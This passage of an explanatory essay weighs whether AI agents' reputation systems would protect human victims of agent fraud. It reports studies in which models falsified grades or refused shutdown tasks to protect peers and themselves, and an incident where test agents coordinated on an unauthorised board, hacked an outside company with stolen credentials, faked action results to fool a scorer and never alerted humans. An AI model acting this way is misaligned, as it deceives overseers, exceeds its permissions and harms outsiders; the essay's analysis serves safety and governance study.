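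Models protected cooperative peers most strongly, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. A company that wants an accurate review can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false grade.

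*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that models differ in how they handle shutdown decisions. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and classified their behaviour as overriding instructions, refusing or complying fully. Mentioning a peer also made two of the models protect themselves more often, with the rate rising from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

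These results do not show that models care about one another. Kahn lists explanations that the researchers consider possible, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data and safety training that has made models too reluctant to cause any harm. A real motive to protect peers is also possible. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) say that the scenarios were artificial, that the models may have recognised a test and that talk of loyalty treats the models too much like people. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

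The critics may be right about motive, but that would make little practical difference, because a false grade misleads whoever relies on it whether the grader was loyal or playing a part. The objection about artificial tests is more serious, because a model that behaves this way only in obvious tests would do little damage in a real market. The researchers repeated some of the scenarios with software that companies use to run agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer, although the company and its shutdown were still fictional.

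### The same protection for human colleagues

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested four models for loyalty to other AI systems by replacing the endangered AI peer with a human employee. The history of cooperation stayed the same, and the company would fire the employee after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. A separate check confirmed that the models' reports almost always referred to the employee as a person.

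This is the best evidence so far against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it isn't conclusive. If each version of one scenario ran 50 times, the comparison could miss a difference of up to about 20 percentage points. In the replication, Gemini 3 Flash's rates also differed from the original ones by more than 20 points, though those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models were generally more protective. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective, which makes it hard to predict what more capable models will do.

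Loyalty that doesn't favor AI systems over humans could still work against the photographer. If models protect whoever has cooperated with them, the freight agent will protect the partners it knows, most of which will be other agents. It may have carried the shop's parcels for a year and never dealt with the photographer. It could then be lenient with the purchasing agent because they have a history. If the photographer had been its customer for a year and the shop were new, the same tendency might help her.

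### When agents grade other agents

A registry in which agents rate one another depends on graders that report failures. The models in the shutdown experiments protected their peers, whereas Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents filed false reports against their rivals. Incentives may explain the difference, since the misaligned agents competed for users, while the models in the shutdown experiments had nothing to gain from a peer's removal. A registry might need safeguards against both false reports and agents protecting their peers, because an agent can have rivals and partners in the same market.

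Leniency reduces the value of a good grade. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 agents deserve to fail a review, and that graders who know the agents well pass 80% of those 10. Then 98 agents pass, and 8 of them, or about 8%, should have failed. A carrier learns almost nothing from a pass, since it already knew that 10% of all agents were bad. If the graders are strangers to the agents and pass only 20% of those who deserve to fail, 92 agents pass and 2 of them, or about 2%, should have failed.

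A registry could therefore assign graders that have never worked with the agent under review. This would not remove the problem, because models also protected uncooperative peers. The registry could also avoid telling graders what will happen to an agent that fails. In the shutdown experiments, the models had information that an honest grade would lead to another model being shut down, which is much harsher than losing a freight contract. Graders might be more honest if the penalties were milder, but the studies do not show this.

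People could also recheck some reviews. Axios reported that Dawn Song, who led the original research, warned that oversight fails if the monitoring model is protecting the models it monitors. Unless the registry accepted complaints from humans, false grades would probably hide fraud against people more easily than fraud against agents.

### The missing test of AI observers

No published experiment seems to have compared how AI observers judge an agent that harmed a human with how they judge an agent that harmed another agent. The studies of points, prose and shutdowns measure allocation, taste and loyalty rather than reputation, so none gives a value for w, the weight on harm to humans. Hostile posts about humans on Moltbook would not give one either, because an agent can post insults and still refuse to do business with another agent that cheats people.

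A researcher could run the test fairly easily by giving a freight agent the purchasing agent's record and asking it to decide whether to ship the shop's stock on credit. The record would always describe the false refund in the same words, but the seller would be a human in some versions and an agent in others. A third version would leave unclear which it was, because the agents in the points experiment became biased again when they had doubts. Some freight agents would see a clean record, to measure how often they refuse credit even without a false refund.

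Suppose the freight agent refused credit to 10% of shops with clean records, 60% of those that had cheated an agent and 50% of those that had cheated a human. Cheating an agent would raise the refusal rate by 50 percentage points and cheating a human by 40, so the freight agent would count harm to a human four fifths as much as harm to an agent. People gave the treatment of bots about the same relative weight in Harrell and Traeger's experiment. The researcher would need roughly 400 decisions on each version to reliably detect a difference between 60% and 50%, which is cheap with language models.

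The researcher could also vary whether the complaint was in the photographer's own words or a model's, and whether the freight agent had worked with the shop before. The credit decision would be a better measure than a moral rating. In Tateishi and Imada's study, participants' ratings of donors did not match their choices about whom to help. A model that detects a test of bias might also give the fraud a harsh rating and still ship the stock.

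## What deployed agents and their reputation systems record

Agents on live platforms sometimes affect real outsiders and leave records that researchers can count, though nobody controls the conditions there as an experimenter could in the proposed credit test. The most informative records so far come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and from an attack that OpenAI's agents made on another company in July.

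### Which norms agents defend on Moltbook

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities, but people can only watch. Researchers have found several signs that agents there object to one another's conduct. This evidence is relevant to the photographer's case only if the agents' norms protect people.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents reply to instructions that might be risky to follow. They searched 39,026 posts for words that could prompt an agent to act, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found that 7,173 posts (18.4%) contained at least one. They then sorted 5,712 comments by keyword, counting those with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. These comments were more common under posts with action words than under other posts. Most comments were neutral, and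 few were hostile.

This is weak evidence of a norm. The action words include "do" and "use", so a post about favourite novels could count as an instruction. Longer posts are more likely to contain such a word, and they may also attract more careful replies whatever they recommend. Even if real risks prompted the warnings, they mainly protect the agents that might follow the instructions, and their owners. An agent that runs malicious code could leak its owner's passwords. A post advising agents to claim false refunds would pose no such danger to its readers, so agents that warn one another about unsafe code might not object to it.

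Agents also complained about spam. An agent can trade tokens under a scheme called mbc-20 by posting short blocks of code, and such posts made up 57% of the million or so that Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected from Moltbook's first month. On 9 February they made up 96%. The researchers then looked for objections in 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Ninety of these discussed the scheme:

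| Communities that discussed mbc-20 | Number | Number with at least one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Code posts had appeared there | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Code posts had not appeared there | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in the bottom row as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries. But the agents may have been complaining on their own behalf, since one objected that its own feed was "90% JSON blobs". Either way, the norm protects the agents' shared space and the platform. A complaint about spam in general doesn't damage any particular agent's reputation, and the study did not test whether agents treated the spammers worse afterwards.

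Reports of hostility towards humans come closest to the photographer's concerns. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites Riegler and Gautam, who studied 19,802 posts, found widespread anti-human sentiment and rated Moltbook a critical risk. A norm against such posts would protect people, or at least encourage regard for them. But agents on Moltbook seldom object to anything. In a larger collection of 6.7 million comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 with a downvote, or about one in 6,000. Agents also left up passwords and access keys that others had leaked, which endangered the agents' own owners. If agents also failed to object to hostile posts, that would not show that they agreed with the posts.

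Moltbook already has a reputation score, called karma, which adds up the votes an agent receives. The freight agent would learn very little from it, because 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. The agents also keep no memory between sessions, and 91.4% of those that posted never returned to their own threads. An agent can therefore penalise another for misconduct in an earlier session only if the platform displays a useful record.

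### Owners and instructions behind the posts

People influence all of this behaviour. Most agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that the agent fetches a file of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it. Moltbook changed these instructions six times during the 40 days of the study. New limits on posting took effect immediately, but agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. An apparent norm among agents may therefore be an instruction that someone at Moltbook wrote.

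Owners can also tell their agents what to post. To register an agent, a person confirms an email address and posts on X. These steps link the account to a person but do not prove that a language model writes the account's posts. Manik and Wang still treat every post as an agent's own work.

This problem is most serious for the hostile posts. An AI that appears to plot against humanity attracts attention, so its owner has a reason to request or write such a post. The complaints about spam are somewhat stronger evidence because fewer people would gain from faking them. The warnings about risky instructions may result from training, since developers teach models to caution people about unsafe code and would expect them to caution other agents too. These observations don't show how agents would judge one another without human guidance, but agents that trade for businesses will also have owners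 and instructions.

### An attack on an outside company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

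The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second could have deleted Hugging Face machines but refrained because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its stolen access for other purposes.

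In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or object. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. This is the closest the incident comes to what the photographer needs, because one agent objected to another's treatment of a human outsider and the other agent listened. But the agent that objected has the same name as the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials for the board, so the same agent may have objected to manipulating a person while helping others to break into a company.

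A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others thought they had no way to report. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which agents penalised another agent for attacking Hugging Face.

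### How the agents on the board treated one another

The same agents developed detailed rules about their conduct towards one another. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work, and they recognised one another as owners of particular files. When one of these files disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent hesitated to replace it, looked for a precedent and announced a countdown so that others could object. Agents apologised for false alarms. One considered that it might be unfair to withhold a discovery from other agents that had their own deadlines.

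These rules could also work against outsiders. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that the board had placed no hold on using them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It treated the lack of objection from other agents as permission, although the credentials belonged to someone else. This resembles the double standard in Masuda's model.

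Wijk and colleagues did not measure reputation on the board, but they identified agents that became influential. One of them made a breakthrough in the attack and quickly became one of its coordinators, assigning work to others. This suggests that an agent could gain standing by being useful to other agents, even when being useful meant harming an outsider. That would be worse for the photographer than having her loss ignored. But usefulness is not the only possible explanation. The agent that sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods had inherited another agent's notes and had a large budget of its own, so it may have led because it had the time and information.

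Some agents also recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing their own tests. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the results would help hundreds. The volunteer reasoned that fairness required it to continue, and appears to have agreed. It thus seems to have given more weight to a promise to fellow agents than most agents gave to Hugging Face's interests.

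The incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model might cooperate more readily than agents from rival companies, and one researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. The agents were also being evaluated, and many had impossible tasks. A purchasing agent with an ordinary job and a human employer might behave better.

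Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. It may have missed some objections or made the agents' conduct seem more reasonable than it was. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

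### Whether an agent can have a reputation

Some researchers think reputation is the wrong way to govern agents, whether the victims are humans or other agents. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation works only if the same party persists over time, behaves fairly consistently, remembers what happened, minds being penalised and cannot easily return under a new name. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each has one body. An agent consists of replaceable parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its owner can change any of them without changing its name.

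The camera shop, for example, could build a perfect record with an honest purchasing agent and then instruct it to recover as much money as possible from sellers. The agent's score would stay the same even though the conduct it was supposed to predict had changed. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering. An owner could also discard an agent with a bad reputation, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. Even if the owner changed nothing, an agent could earn a high score through thousands of small honest deals and then cheat in a large one.

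They compare the problem to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. They think agents are a harder case, because an agent doesn't even have a single body that a court could treat as the responsible party. With people who have the disorder, courts have struggled for more than a century over whom to hold responsible when one personality state commits an offence.

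Hu and colleagues accept that holding the owner responsible works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, until the person at the top neither understands nor controls what happens, and to fail completely for agents that support themselves and have no owner. That may be a serious problem later, but the lens case involves a shop, and a record attached to it would survive any change of software.

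Companies have reputations even though they also lack bodies. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation ultimately matters to people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who face prosecution. This answer seems to help their critics, since an agent's owner can lose money in the same way.

They also argue that punishment cannot reform a model whose internal settings stay fixed while the model is in use. But an agent may not need to learn from past punishment if it can anticipate future punishment, as several models did in Zhu and colleagues' donation game. A bad score can also protect others without changing the offender, because they can avoid the offender.

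Hu and colleagues also doubt that agents can learn from what happens to others. The July incident, which came after their paper, suggests that agents sometimes can. When one agent's run ended after a dangerous experiment, others warned the board not to repeat it and became more cautious. Agents also tried to establish lasting identities. After worries about impersonation, at least 19 published keys that let others check who had signed a message, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. But a signature cannot show that the agent using a name still has the same model or instructions, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

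Hu and colleagues would replace most reputation with controls that operate before harm occurs. One such control ties an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its score. This would stop the shop from benefiting from an old record, but it could leave honest agents without a record. If carriers trusted only scores based on at least 100 jobs, an agent that completed 40 jobs a month and received a new model every two months would never qualify, because its score would reset at 80 jobs. Keeping a record for the owner as well as the agent would avoid this.

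Other controls wouldn't require a score. A marketplace could withhold the purchasing agent's refund until the agent returned the lens and the photographer confirmed its condition. This would prevent the fraud even if no other agent gave weight to her interests, but designers can build such checks only for harms they foresee.

### Who can put a complaint on the record

Most of the proposed reputation systems record something about an agent's identity or past transactions. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu and colleagues discuss several, including ERC-8004, which ties an agent's identity to a wallet address on the Ethereum blockchain, and "Know Your Agent" schemes, which imitate the checks that banks make on new customers. These systems and ordinary marketplaces would help the photographer in different ways:

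| System | What it could show the freight agent | Main obstacle for the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | The public record attached to the agent's wallet address | The blockchain can show which wallet posted a complaint but not whether the complaint is true |
| Know Your Agent | Who is responsible for the agent | Proof of identity says little about how the agent treats people |
| Marketplace | The results of disputes, if the marketplace publishes them | Agents outside the marketplace may never look |

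ERC-8004 uses a public blockchain, so anyone can read its records, including the freight agent. Adding a record is harder, because the photographer would need a wallet and would normally have to pay a small fee. A Know Your Agent scheme would be more useful to her for finding out whom to sue.

The marketplace is best placed to check her story because it has the order, the messages and perhaps photographs of the lens. Its records also list her as the seller. In a registry of freight jobs, she is a third party, like a resident whose driveway a carrier's vans keep blocking. If the registry accepts feedback only from an agent's clients, neither can file a complaint there, however serious the harm.

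If anyone could file a complaint, people like the photographer could, but so could a rival with a thousand fake accounts. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation system can treat all accounts alike and still resist such fakes. The freight agent might therefore count only complaints from accounts with long trading records, which would exclude most of the fakes but also the photographer.

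A registry could instead accept complaints from anyone who can prove their identity and their connection to the incident. The photographer could supply an order number, and the resident dated photographs of the vans. Complainants could then build reliability scores, as in Ye and Steinhardt's system. The registry could also accept findings directly from marketplaces and small-claims courts, so the photographer would not have to prove her case twice.

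Even a verified complaint may have no effect if the registry averages it with everything else. Suppose a shop has paid for 2,000 shipments and ten people have proved frauds against it. If each counts as one event, 99.5% of its record is good, and a carrier that requires 98% will accept it. A separate count of proven frauds would show the problem, but a freight agent interested only in payment could ignore that count. The registry could solve this by withholding approval from any shop with an unpaid judgment, whatever the shop's average.

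### Penalties that do not depend on what agents value

Even if agents give no weight to harm to humans, people can still penalize it. For example, a marketplace could require the owner of each purchasing agent to leave a deposit. Suppose the shop gains $300 from the false refund, but must repay the photographer and forfeit the deposit if she proves the fraud. If victims prove one fraud in ten, a deposit of $2,700 makes the shop's expected loss equal to its gain. If they prove half, a deposit of $300 is enough. Better checking would therefore let honest small shops trade with much smaller deposits.

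Legal liability works in a similar way. A shop that has to pay for its agent's frauds has a reason to choose an honest agent and give it careful instructions. For the freight agent to take those frauds into account as well, its own company must have something to lose. An insurer could charge carriers more for serving shops with proven frauds, or the law could penalize carriers that knowingly help a fraudster. The freight agent would then refuse the shop to save its company money, and its developer would not have to teach it concern for photographers.

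Liability requires someone who can be sued. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for "algorithmic corporations", which AIs would run but humans would own. Each could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. The photographer could then sue the corporation even if no person had decided to cheat her. But if the corporation owned almost nothing, a judgment against it would be nearly worthless, so the law would also need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

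Moltbook's checklist suggests that how a platform gives agents such rules matters. A platform that wanted freight agents to take human complaints seriously could make looking up each new customer a required step before offering credit. Since an agent can skip a step in a checklist, it would be safer still if the platform's software refused to complete the contract until the agent had looked up the customer.

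### Ways around an official score

Agents might respond by keeping a record of their own. OpenAI's agents used an earlier message board in June, and the company erased it on 6 July. New experiments began the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again in less than 24 hours. Those agents wanted to cheat on a test, whereas freight agents would have an ordinary commercial reason to tell one another which customers pay. The camera shop might rank near the top of a private list of good payers, whatever the official registry recorded about its frauds. If scrupulous carriers turned the shop away, others could charge it slightly more and still win its business.

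The shop could also order through a second company with a clean record, or its agent could falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the recorded results of actions in at least 96 of the transcripts they studied, or about 7%. All the examples were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Still, a registry should not rely only on an agent's own account of what it did.

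Official scores are hardest to avoid when agents depend on institutions that use them. A carrier that gives the shop thirty days to pay may need an insurer to cover the debt and a court to enforce it. If the insurer refuses to cover shops with proven frauds, the carrier bears the whole risk, and a private list of good payers may not reassure it enough. But the shop could pay in advance, and losing the use of its money for thirty days might then be its entire penalty for cheating the photographer.
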